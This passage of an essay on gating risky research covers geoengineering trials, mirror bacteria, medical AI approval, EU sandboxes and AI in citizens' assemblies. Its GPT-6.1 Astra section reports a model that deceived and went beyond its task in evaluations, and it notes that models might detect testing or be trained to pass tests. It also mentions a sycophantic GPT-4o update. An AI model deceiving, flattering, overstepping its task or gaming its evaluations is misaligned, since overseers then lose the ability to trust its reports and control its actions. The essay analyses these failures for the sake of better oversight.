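| The trial is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks | Passed |
| The trial complies with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders | Pass pending |
| The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and will review them as information emerges | Pass pending |
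| The team has ways to find out what the public and other interested groups think of those uses | Pass pending |

The trial never took place. Members of the project give different reasons in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012). Watson thought it was too early to test even a harmless model when no international rules existed for the technology. A patent application for the delivery system also troubled him. Two of the project's engineers and a consultant had filed it before SPICE began, and the rest of the team learned its details only a year into the project. Hugh Hunt, one of the two engineers, attributed the cancellation to the funder's delay. "It's their money," he said, and the team had waited long enough.

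Both accounts can be true, since the EPSRC stopped the trial from starting and the team then gave it up. Watson explained that any postponement amounted to cancellation, because the results would lose their value as the project neared its end. This shows a weakness in the gate's design, because without a deadline for the decision, a funder can end an experiment without ever concluding that it should not happen. The five criteria also omitted patents and who might profit, although the patent did much to damage confidence in the trial.

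The unanswered questions were all about the future technology, not the balloon. In public workshops, almost everyone was willing to let the trial go ahead, but very few were comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere. Macnaghten concluded that it is hard to govern research separately from deployment, and that focusing on physical risk can be misleading. Entrenchment supports this view, since a successful trial attracts money and makes the next one easier to justify. Watson, however, noted that aircraft could already carry sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, so the balloon would not have made anything newly possible.

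It seems reasonable to require a team to explain what its experiment might lead to, and to set out the conditions for the next stage. Requiring a settled public view of planetary cooling before anyone may pump water up a hose is much harder to defend, because it puts the hardest question first, when people know least about the answer.

### SCoPEx and later outdoor trials

A team at Harvard met similar resistance with SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment. The team planned eventually to release a small quantity of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. The first flight, from Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021, would only have tested whether the balloon could carry the equipment. *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the scientists cancelled the flight that spring. The Saami Council, which represents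 an indigenous people of the region, had objected, and the project's advisory committee had recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden. Harvard ended the project in March 2024, according to New Consensus' *past SAI experiments*.

Some outdoor research has continued. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency agreed to fund several small outdoor experiments, provided that each team first published an environmental assessment and consulted local people. These conditions are easier to meet than those for SPICE because they concern the experiment itself. But funders can impose conditions only on people who want their money. Since 2022 Make Sunsets, an American company, has launched balloons of sulphur dioxide and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them, without having to satisfy any research council's panel.

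### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that normally limit bacterial populations recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

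Nobody has made a mirror cell. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) estimate that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years. Some had already started working towards one. According to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala's laboratory was taking preliminary steps when she and her colleagues talked to biosecurity experts, whose questions alarmed them.

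In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science* that recommended against permitting or funding research aimed at creating mirror bacteria "unless compelling evidence emerges" that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous (quoted in GMWatch). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leading scientists in China, Europe and the United States, including several who used to work towards creating mirror bacteria, now agree that they should not be created.

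Other bodies have since taken up the recommendation, though most can only advise. Participants at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. BBC Science Focus reported that in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that the ability to build mirror life was growing. Laboratories had already made several mirror components, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material.

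The most forceful decision so far came on 20 July 2026, when the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bars federal funding for the most dangerous kinds of biological research, a category that explicitly includes creating "mirror organisms", according to Clemson University's summary for its researchers. The policy states that such research should not happen anywhere "in any circumstance", but a funding ban cannot stop a wealthy private laboratory from attempting it. Before the policy appeared, the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explained that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety and that federal rules mostly do not cover privately funded work.

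### Why these scientists stopped before a prototype

The scientists at Asilomar also faced untested organisms, but they chose to continue with precautions. The 2024 group decided differently, partly because precautions may not be enough for mirror life. Using weakened bacteria solved much of the problem at Asilomar, but the 2024 group opposed making mirror bacteria even with similar engineered safeguards. If the organism is as dangerous as they fear, a single escape could be irreversible, as could a deliberate release by someone who had removed the safeguards. A pilot limits harm by limiting the number of users, but keeping an experiment small does not stop an escaped cell from multiplying.

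The scientists also had little to lose. The Carnegie Endowment reports that, by most accounts, mirror bacteria would have no substantial benefits. Some mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs, but chemists can produce these without a living mirror cell. Recombinant DNA, by contrast, promised to transform biology. The case of mirror bacteria therefore comes close to meeting the conditions under which Stephen Gardiner would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The timing was also convenient, because a working mirror cell was at least a decade away and no industry depended on it.

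The scientists asked for evidence that would change their minds, so their opposition to building a mirror cell is in principle reversible. Researchers can gather some of that evidence without building one, for example by observing how immune cells react to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce. Their position therefore differs from Paul Ramsey's argument against IVF, in which only the forbidden attempt could supply the evidence. But some research on mirror components would also help anyone who wanted to assemble an organism. The United Nations board expects continued progress to make assembly cheaper and to widen the range of people who might try it. Funders have agreed much more readily on forbidding the finished cell than on which components to forbid.

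### A decision procedure for medical AI

Hospitals rarely face a danger of that kind, but they do need a procedure for ordinary decisions about software. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) propose one for systems whose inner workings nobody can fully explain. The hospital first checks whether there is a reasonable scientific case that the system can do the job. It then looks for practical, ethical and legal obstacles, such as biased training data or old equipment. Next it weighs the possible harms against the benefits and puts the system in one of three classes, which determine what approval and evidence the system needs.

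| Class | Approval and oversight | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk ("standard use") | No ethics committee, little human checking | Monitoring in use | Writing discharge summaries |
| Moderate risk ("innovative use") | Research ethics committee, regular human checking | A comparison with present practice, such as a randomised trial | Judging how urgently emergency patients need care |
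| High risk ("experimental use") | Research ethics committee, continuous human checking | Early studies of safety and usefulness | Choosing embryos for IVF |

Finally, the hospital considers whether the system is worth its cost and whether patients must consent to it.

Allen and colleagues apply the procedure to Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would talk to patients in the weeks before surgery and obtain their consent. Consent-GPT passes the first step because a randomised trial found that language models can give clinical information about as well as doctors. At the second step, the main obstacle is that the model may serve some groups worse than others, though better training data might correct this. Installing it should be easy, since patients could use their own phones.

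At the third step, the benefits are better-informed patients and more time for doctors. The harms are that Consent-GPT might misstate the risks of an operation, fail to notice that a patient is confused or under pressure from relatives, or steer people towards agreeing. Allen and colleagues judge the risk moderate and the benefits probably greater. The hospital would therefore need approval from its research ethics committee and a trial comparing the chatbot with ordinary consent conversations. At first the surgeon would review every patient's consent, and later perhaps only the cases that the chatbot, a clinician or the patient flagged. Any patient could refuse the chatbot and talk to a person.

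The procedure works well as a list of questions, but its formula for benefits is faulty. Allen and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm times its severity, divided by confidence in those estimates. This sensibly makes a poorly understood harm count for more, but they use the same formula for benefits. Suppose a benefit of size 10 has a 50% chance of occurring. If the hospital's confidence in these figures is 0.9, the expected benefit is about 5.6. If its confidence is only 0.25, the expected benefit rises to 20, so weak evidence makes the system look better. A cautious hospital should multiply benefits by confidence instead of dividing.

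Allen and colleagues also deliberately set no numerical boundaries between the classes, to keep the procedure flexible. They classify software that allocates donated livers as moderate-risk, although they describe its mistakes as a matter of life and death, and software that selects embryos as high-risk. Other people could easily reverse the two. This matters because the clinicians and managers who want a system also classify it, and a system in the lowest class avoids the ethics committee. When it is unclear whether the benefits outweigh the risks, the clinicians and managers are supposed to consult outside experts. The proposal fails if the experts agree that it should, but it can go ahead if they are divided.

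### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

In *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (Sullivan, 2026), Clair Sullivan, who studies digital health, comments on nine recommendations for trials of AI that works without a clinician checking each result. She argues that ethical guidance becomes enforceable only when the trial's plan states thresholds and responses beforehand. If the system performs worse for one group of patients, the plan should already say whether the hospital will modify it, restrict it, watch it more closely or withdraw it. The plan should also name the people who can suspend the system and specify which software updates require a new assessment, because a trial tests only one version. Independent reviewers should be able to check that the team followed the plan.

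Under one possible rule for Consent-GPT, surgeons would review its first 200 conversations, and the hospital would suspend it as soon as they found an eighth serious error. If the true error rate is 2%, which the hospital has decided is acceptable, the rule has about a 5% chance of suspending the system needlessly. If the true rate is 6%, the rule has about a 92% chance of suspending it. People can debate these numbers before the trial, when nobody knows which side they will favour. Without a set limit, the same people would have to decide after the seventh or twelfth error whether to suspend the system, and by then some of them would have a stake in continuing the project.

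Sullivan also warns against measuring only the software's accuracy. A program that detects eye disease in people with diabetes may find more cases without helping anyone if the clinic has no appointments for the patients the program refers. She wants each clinic to document before the trial that it can treat the people the software finds.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. It said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond what it was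 supposed to do in pursuit of a task. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected it to be much better at working without human help. That would have made both faults more dangerous, because nobody would be watching each step.

OpenAI set this rule for itself, ran the tests and made the decision. The rule applied between a finished prototype and deployment, so it prevented the model's release, at a cost to the company, but not its development. The decision shows that iterative deployment doesn't require releasing every model to learn from it. When OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, its tests had not included sycophancy. In 2026 it tested for the relevant faults and acted on the results. Jackson credits the company for this but argues that a private business should not make the decision.

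In mid-November, about seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A successor could appear this quickly because the developer had corrected the faults, or because it had merely found a version that passed a weak gate. If a set of tests wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time, and the errors are independent, a company that tries three dangerous versions has a 49% chance of getting at least one through. The risk is greater if developers train each version until it does well on the same tests, or if models can detect when they are being tested. A developer that intends to try again therefore needs some tests it has not used before, and a standard that stays the same from one version to the next.

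### Regulatory sandboxes in the European Union

Governments can also run staged trials themselves. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer tests an AI system for a limited time under the supervision of a public authority. The two agree on a plan for what they will test and how. Some trials take place in real conditions. At the end, the authority writes a report, which the developer can use as evidence when it applies for approval to sell the system.

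The authority can suspend the trial if it finds a significant risk that nobody can reduce. The developer remains liable for any damage to other people, but does not face fines under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection from fines gives developers a reason to reveal problems they might otherwise hide. Taking part is voluntary, so the power to suspend covers the trial and not the developer's other work. A developer that expects a bad result can stay out, though it must still meet the Act's requirements before selling a high-risk system.

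The original Act required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to extend this deadline to 2 August 2027. They also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The later dates give authorities time to build sandboxes before most developers need them, but they also let developers sell high-risk systems for longer without meeting those duties.

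### How the cases compare

| Case | Can people undo a mistake? | Can they contain a trial? | Who has to comply? | Commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Perhaps not, if an organism spread | Mostly, with weakened bacteria | A modest number of laboratories, many with one funder | Low at first |
| SPICE | Yes, for the balloon | Yes | One team | Low, apart from the patent |
| Mirror life | Probably not | Not reliably | Every capable laboratory in the world | Low |
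| Consent-GPT | Usually, before the operation | Yes, one hospital at a time | Each hospital that wants it | Moderate |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI can withdraw the model but not undo what it has done | Partly, inside the company | One company for one model, all its rivals for a general limit | High |

Where the first gate belongs depends on whether mistakes can be reversed and whether the trial can be contained. A hospital can let Consent-GPT talk to patients early on, because a surgeon can catch its mistakes before anyone operates. The case for stopping before a prototype is strong only when a mistake would be irreversible and nobody can reliably contain the trial. Of these cases, only mirror life clearly meets both conditions. By this standard, the panel's gate for SPICE was stricter than necessary for a trial involving only two baths of water. It makes more sense for full-scale cooling, which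 would affect every country and might be dangerous to stop abruptly.

The number of actors matters most when a single breach would be enough to cause a disaster. If each of three laboratories has a 95% chance of keeping to a ban, the chance that all of them will is 86%. With twenty laboratories, it falls to 36%. This is a good reason to settle the rules for mirror life now, while few people could build it. The number of actors matters much less for Consent-GPT, because a careless hospital endangers only its own patients.

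Commercial pressure was slight in most of the cases where people stopped. When the scientists met at Asilomar, recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, and hardly anybody stands to make money from mirror bacteria. Those two pauses are therefore poor evidence that a pause would hold in an industry with products to sell. OpenAI's decision to give up GPT-6.1 Astra when it was almost ready is better evidence. But the company had a replacement on sale within two months, and its rivals did not have to stop. Nobody has yet seen a leading AI company hold a model back for a year while its competitors released theirs.

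## Who should lead the assessment

A stage gate works only if suitable people set and enforce it. Scientists led the pauses on recombinant DNA and mirror life, which restricted their own field, and OpenAI tested and judged its own model. Leading an ethical assessment involves four tasks: choosing the questions, designing the prototype, judging whether the risks are acceptable, and holding the power to stop the project. These tasks need different kinds of knowledge, so a group that should lead one of them may have little claim to lead another.

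### Four tasks

Whoever chooses the questions decides what the assessment will examine. If nobody asks whether a hospital's patient-ranking software is unfair to people who speak little English, even an excellent trial may not reveal whether it is. The organisers of the Dutch smart-meter pilots made this kind of mistake when they studied energy savings but did not ask households about privacy. Anyone should be able to propose a question, since doing so takes little effort. But no trial can measure everything, so the people who make the final selection need to know how the work goes wrong and what patients stand to lose.

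Developers should usually lead the design of the prototype, because they know what they can build and how it is likely to break. They still need practitioners to tell them when they have misunderstood the work.

Developers and practitioners can supply facts needed to judge whether the risks are acceptable, such as how often the software and nurses each make dangerous mistakes. But suppose the software shortens everyone's wait and ranks one patient in 500 dangerously low. Skill in programming or nursing can't settle whether patients should have to accept that exchange. Patients bear the risk, so they or their representatives should decide. This is one reason for van de Poel's condition that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment.

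The power to stop using a technology should go to someone who can see the results, act quickly and lose nothing by stopping. One person rarely meets all three requirements. A nurse can disregard a dangerous ranking from the software within seconds, but she can't tell from one shift whether the hospital should stop using it. An independent board can judge that from several months of data, but it meets too seldom to protect tonight's patients. It therefore makes sense to let anyone on the ward pause the software and let the board decide whether to restart it.

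| Task | Practitioners | Developers | Ethicists | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | Know where the work goes wrong | Know the system's weak points | Know what went wrong elsewhere | Know what they could lose |
| Designing the prototype | Correct false ideas about the work | Lead | Turn values into requirements | Try it and object |
| Judging the risks | Describe how well present methods work | Supply test results | Check the reasoning | Decide, usually through representatives |
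| Stopping | Pause it at once | Withdraw or repair it | Warn the independent board | Opt out or complain to the board |

### The case for practitioners

Practitioners have skills they cannot fully put into words, including the know-how gained by using a technology. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient has gone quiet in a worrying way long before she could explain what she saw. Developers who work only from the hospital's written procedures will build software that fits those procedures, which may differ a good deal from what nurses do.

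Practitioners also know what their practice is for. Software could cut the average wait in an emergency department by moving patients with minor injuries to the front, because each takes only a few minutes to treat. A nurse would see at once that this defeats the purpose of ranking patients, which is to reach the sickest first, but a developer might count it as a success.

Practitioners are also often the first to see a failure. The expert testers who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update felt that something was slightly off, while the company's numbers looked good. But practitioners notice striking failures more easily than statistical ones. Suppose the software should rank no more than 4% of patients with little English too low, but it ranks 12% of them too low. A nurse who sees 25 such patients a month will see about three mistakes instead of one, and may well attribute the difference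 to chance. To find that failure, someone has to collect records from the whole hospital.

### The case against practitioners deciding alone

A new technology may threaten or improve practitioners' jobs, income or status. This interest is a reason to check their objections, though it doesn't make them false. Practitioners can also become attached to their current methods, and may stop noticing their own mistakes while clearly seeing a new tool's. In the late 1840s, many doctors rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that washing their hands in a chlorine solution prevented deaths in childbirth. They had as much practical experience of childbirth as anyone, but it did not help them see that they were spreading the disease that caused these deaths.

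The more basic objection is that knowing the size of a risk gives nobody the right to impose it. A surgeon may know better than anyone that an operation kills 3% of patients, but the patient decides whether to have it. A profession goes beyond its expertise when it decides which risks are acceptable for a whole city. Practitioners therefore have a strong claim to help choose the questions and to pause a trial, but only a weak one to decide what other people should risk.

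### Contributing to a field and conversing in it

Deciding who counts as an expert is difficult when some of the relevant people have no qualifications. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, thought that their field had shown why technical decisions should not be left to certified scientists, but had not worked out how far participation should extend beyond them. They called this the problem of extension. In a later summary, they say their theory opposes both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of expertise.

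Collins and Evans's main distinction is between two levels of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it, while those with interactional expertise can hold an interesting conversation with the people who do the work but can't do it themselves. They took the distinction from their own experience, since sociologists who study physicists learn to talk about the physics but hardly ever take part in it. A hospital ethicist who can discuss a diagnosis with doctors but could not make one has interactional expertise in medicine.

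Collins and Evans count people as experts if they have the relevant experience, whether or not they hold a certificate. They give a scientist who comments on a subject outside their specialism no more technical authority than any other citizen. By this standard, a brilliant AI developer is a member of the public when the subject is nursing. Someone who has led work in a closely related field falls in between, because they know from experience what making a contribution involves. For example, the director of many drug trials could probably manage a trial of medical software without being able to write the software.

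Collins and Evans also separate the technical part of a decision from the political part. Experts have a special say in the technical part because of what they know. In the political part, everyone with a stake in the outcome has a right to a say, and experts have that right only as citizens. The same distinction separates designing a prototype from judging whether its risks are acceptable.

When two groups of experts have to combine their knowledge, at least one must be able to converse in the other's field, and only that group can take responsibility for combining the two. If the other group can't follow the conversation, Collins and Evans think someone who can should represent it. AIDS activists in the United States solved this problem by learning the language of clinical research themselves, so they could speak for patients in decisions about drug trials.

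### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The best-known case of expertise without credentials comes from Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), which is based on interviews with hill farmers in north-west England. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on their land. Scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the effects as negligible. But according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, government tests on 13 May had already found lamb with 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram, 50% above the official limit. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected parts of Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks. Restrictions across the UK affected about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep.

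After three weeks the government extended the ban indefinitely. The scientists had based their forecast on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The hills have acid, peaty soils, from which the caesium passed into the grass and back into the lambs. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when Wynne wrote.

The scientists also tested whether spreading the mineral bentonite on the ground would reduce the contamination. They fenced sheep into separate plots to compare different amounts. The farmers warned them that hill sheep were used to roaming open land and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and Wynne reports that they later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

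The farmers made a specific prediction that turned out to be right, which is good evidence of expertise. But this is one case, and their expertise had limits. They knew about sheep and hills but did not discover the mistake about soil chemistry, which became apparent only over the next two years as contamination stayed high. Many also accused the scientists of conspiring with a government that wanted to undermine hill farming, but the mistaken forecasts were not proof of that.

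Collins and Evans interpret the case as a failure to combine two kinds of contributory expertise. The scientists needed only enough understanding of hill farming to learn from the farmers, but seemed unwilling to acquire it. Someone who could talk to both sides, such as a scientist from an environmental group, might have put the farmers' objections in terms that were harder to dismiss.

Of the four tasks, the farmers should have helped with designing the trial. They had a much weaker claim to decide how much caesium was acceptable in lamb, because other people would eat it and the farmers needed to sell it. Wynne objected in 2003 that Collins and Evans had assumed everyone agrees what the question is. He argued that public disputes about science are often about which questions matter, and that experts should not settle that by themselves. This objection seems right, and it is why choosing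 the questions should be a separate task.

### Do moral philosophers have moral expertise?

If judging risks is a moral task, it might seem to belong to moral experts. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that moral philosophers have some claim to be such experts. They have learned to spot bad arguments, they understand moral concepts, and they can spend their working day gathering facts and thinking about a problem, while other people must do this around their jobs. He thought that someone with these advantages should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without them. He was replying to philosophers such as C. D. Broad, who had said that telling people what they ought to do was not part of a moral philosopher's job.

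David Archard disagreed in 2011, arguing that modern moral theories rest on common-sense morality, the basic moral rules that ordinary people already understand and live by. Philosophers test a theory against judgements such as "it is wrong to punish the innocent", and revise it if it conflicts with too many of them. Ordinary people are just as able to make those judgements. Archard rejected several of the usual reasons for doubting philosophers' expertise, including their disagreements with each other and the difficulty of identifying moral experts. He added that even if philosophers did have some limited expertise, the values of autonomy and democracy would be reasons for them not to want others to defer to it.

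The disagreement is partly about which stage of moral reasoning matters most. The advantages Singer describes help people reason from premises to a conclusion, while Archard is concerned with where the premises come from. Some evidence suggests that philosophical training does not make the starting judgements more reliable. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' answers about as much as other people's, although an expert's judgement should not depend on which case comes first. But they covered only a few well-known types of dilemma, and did not test whether philosophers are better at finding flaws in a long policy argument.

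If Archard is right, an ethicist's disagreement with a panel of patients is not in itself a sign that the patients are wrong. The ethicist has to persuade them with reasons they can check for themselves. Ethicists would still have plenty to do, such as pointing out that a hospital is counting the benefits to one group and the harms to another, that it accepted the same risk last year in a different device, or that two people who both talk about fairness mean different things by it.

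If Singer is right, an ethicist's opinion deserves extra weight as evidence, but that does not mean the ethicist should decide. The philosopher David Estlund points out that being correct does not give someone authority over others. For example, a neighbour who knows how you should spend your savings has no right to spend them. On either view, ethicists should advise on whether the risks are acceptable, and somebody else should make the decision.

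### AI in citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people, often about a hundred, who broadly reflect the population. Over several weekends they hear evidence, discuss an issue in small groups with the help of facilitators, and agree on recommendations. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers have run more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums around the world. Assemblies are slow and expensive, so there is strong interest in using AI to run them. It is unusually hard to decide who should lead an assessment of this use of AI. The facilitators are the practitioners and know the work best, but AI might replace them, and the participants are the users, whose influence AI might reduce.

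In 2024 Sammy McKinney, a researcher on democratic innovation, assessed eleven possible uses, mostly of large language models. McKinney judged whether each use would include people equally, leave citizens in control, help them reach considered judgements, keep the process transparent, save money and effort, and let more people take part. The assessment was based on published research, the records of a 2021 global assembly on climate change, and interviews with four experienced practitioners. McKinney did not test any tools.

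| Possible use | Main benefit | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | Cheaper, and fast enough for live discussion | Worse in languages with little training data |
| Sorting the public's ideas for the agenda | The wider public helps to choose the topic | Richer and better-educated people take part more |
| Simplifying and summarising evidence | More people can follow it | Bias and invented facts |
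| Suggesting questions for speakers | Participants challenge experts more | May replace their own questions |
| Answering participants' questions | Help when no expert is present | Especially high risk of misleading them |
| Facilitating | Many more groups can meet | Misses tone, distrust and inequality |
| Measuring the quality of discussion | Facilitators can correct problems at once | None discussed |
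| Playing devil's advocate | Tests a hasty consensus | May push people towards a view |
| Combining the results of many groups | More people's views count | Participants cannot see how it works |
| Drafting consensus statements | Saves time | AI may in effect become a participant |
| Explaining results to the public | Suits different audiences | Bias and invented facts |

McKinney concluded that AI could improve assemblies but called for caution, mainly because of bias, invented facts and the danger of giving machines too much influence. McKinney recommended having people check the AI's output and dividing the work between people and AI. For example, AI could translate documents in advance while human translators handled the more delicate live discussions. McKinney assessed models of the GPT-4 generation, so some of the technical faults may be less serious now. The danger of machine influence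 does not depend on those faults and could grow as models become more persuasive.

The interviews show what practitioners can add to an assessment. Kelly McBride, who helped lead Scotland's Climate Assembly, pointed out that staff can group people's ideas into themes on a whiteboard, where everyone can watch and object. A language model might group the ideas just as well, but the participants could not see how it did so. A developer who checked only the quality of the summary would miss this loss.

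The interviews also show why practitioners' views need checking. McBride and another of the four stressed that AI would facilitate less well than people. They may be right, but they were judging a possible competitor to their own profession, and McKinney did not compare AI with human facilitators. The alternative to AI is also not always a skilled human. One large project used Stanford University's automated facilitator because it would otherwise have needed more than 500 moderators in 19 languages. Without the software, many of those discussions would probably not have happened.

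### Four workshops with a demonstrator

In *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) draw on McKinney's assessment but also tried a working prototype. They held workshops in four cities in October and November 2024 as part of an EU-funded project. About 30 people attended in Brussels, mostly from policymaking bodies and civil society groups. In Madrid, a local organisation recruited 12 people aged 18 to 70, many with experience in community education. The 16 participants in Kraków were economics students, and the 12 in Dublin worked in technology and design.

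The project's prototype, the Demonstrator, was a chatbot built on GPT-4. It answered questions about how the EU could make changes in the labour market fair as AI spreads, and drew on 30 documents, ten each from academia, policy and journalism. Its designers made it slower and more awkward than an ordinary chatbot so that people would stop and think about it. Participants could see the list of sources. They took a 30-question quiz, after which the software openly assigned them one of eight types, such as "technology skeptic" or "worker advocate", and adjusted its answers to fit that type. Each group had to agree on a single question before the facilitator typed it in.

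Ohren and colleagues report that requiring participants to agree on a question worked well. People discussed what they wanted to know and why they preferred different wordings, instead of going straight to solutions. The eight types were less popular. Many participants thought they oversimplified people's views and would deepen divisions. The students in Kraków rejected any source from a government agency, whereas people in Madrid were more doubtful about news media. In both cities, participants asked about local problems that the chatbot knew nothing about. The facilitators were essential, and they had to be able to question the technology as well as the policy.

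This evidence has serious limits. By the paper's own account, the workshops were not real citizens' assemblies. The participants were not a random sample, the sessions lasted between two and a half and five hours, and no decision depended on them. The findings come from observers' notes and interviews with the facilitators, with no comparison group that used an ordinary chatbot or none. Two of the four authors belong to the Democratic Society, which helped design the prototype. Their conclusion that deliberate obstacles made people more thoughtful is plausible, but they were inclined to favour it from the start.

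### The skills that automation may weaken

In a July 2026 paper, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues argue that an assembly also trains its participants in seven civic skills: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (being open about feelings and tolerating conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation. An AI tool could produce better recommendations and still leave citizens less able to deliberate without it.

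The test comes from the scientist David Krakauer, who classifies tools by what happens when they are taken away. People who have trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, so the abacus complements their ability. A tool competes with an ability if the ability declines. The full version of DemNext's paper, *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, uses this distinction to divide automation into three cases. Participants lose almost no practice when transcription and translation are automated. They lose some when a tool writes a first summary for them to revise, but this may be worth it. Handing over the work of making sense of a discussion defeats the purpose of the assembly.

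Facilitators supplied much of the evidence for the last case. One called grouping ideas into themes "the heart of the process", and others had noticed participants lose energy when AI did the grouping. AI was used more gently in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, where 40 people deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each received an AI summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed.

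These reports make a loss of skill plausible but do not measure it. DemNext cites an experiment in which people who had used AI for as little as ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once it was taken away. The experiment did not study deliberation, and the paper leaves measuring civic skills to future research. DemocracyNext, which published the paper, exists to promote assemblies, and many of the people it consulted organise them. They have good reasons to value the slow parts of the process and may be reluctant to lose them.

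### What each method found

McKinney's assessment was the broadest. It compared eleven uses, including some that nobody had built for an assembly, and identified the riskiest without exposing anyone to them. But it could not show how people would react. The workshops revealed that participants in Kraków and Madrid distrusted different sources, and that having to agree on a question changed what a group talked about. The workshops were too short to show whether anyone gained or lost a skill. The 2026 paper drew attention to that possibility by collecting facilitators' observations from many assemblies.

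The methods can also produce different conclusions without either being wrong. In 2024 McKinney treated automatic translation as a threat to equality because it works worse for speakers of less common languages. Two years later, Chwalisz and colleagues described it as having almost no drawbacks. McKinney was considering who gets a fair hearing, while Chwalisz and colleagues were considering whether people lose practice in deliberating. An assessment that covered only one of these questions would be misleading.

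Researchers could test the loss of skill by having some discussion groups sort their own ideas and others revise an AI summary, then later asking all of them to sort new material without help. If the AI groups did worse by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, researchers would need about 64 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An assembly of 120 people in groups of eight has only 15 groups, so organisers would have to work together to include about nine assemblies.

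Facilitators and former participants are the best people to choose the questions for such a trial. Developers should build the tools with facilitators and should not define fairness by themselves. Ohren and colleagues report that the selection algorithm for the 2021 global assembly excluded people from Pacific island states on grounds of fairness, although climate change threatens those states more than most.

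The participants have the best claim to judge whether the risks to their own deliberation are acceptable. An assembly could spend part of its first day deciding which AI tools to allow. It can't decide everything, because the wider public also has an interest in whether its recommendations are trustworthy. The public body that commissions the assembly should therefore set minimum rules. A facilitator should be able to switch a tool off during a session. The body that pays for the assembly may want to save money, and the company that supplies the tool wants to sell it, so neither should have sole power to end its use.

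### Ethicists inside development teams

One way to share leadership is embedded ethics, which Stuart McLennan and colleagues proposed for AI in 2020. An ethicist joins a development team, or at least attends its meetings regularly, from the first plans until the product is in use. McLennan and colleagues insist on regular contact because developers who call an ethicist only when they see a problem will get no help with the problems they overlook. The ethicist should explain the reasons for each recommendation, and the team should agree beforehand how to handle disagreements. The lead developer can keep final responsibility, as a doctor does when a hospital ethicist gives advice.

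In Collins and Evans's terms, an embedded ethicist contributes to ethics and can converse about the technology. The ethicist could therefore translate between developers and the people affected, but only if they also talk to those people. An ethicist who spends every day with engineers may come to understand engineers much better than patients.

Some developers would welcome the help. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on two online focus groups held in 2024 with 13 people who develop medical AI at five American academic institutions. Most had learned about ethics informally, from papers, social media, seminars or supervisors. One began to think seriously about ethics only after journal reviewers raised it, and had too little training to know which problems to look for.

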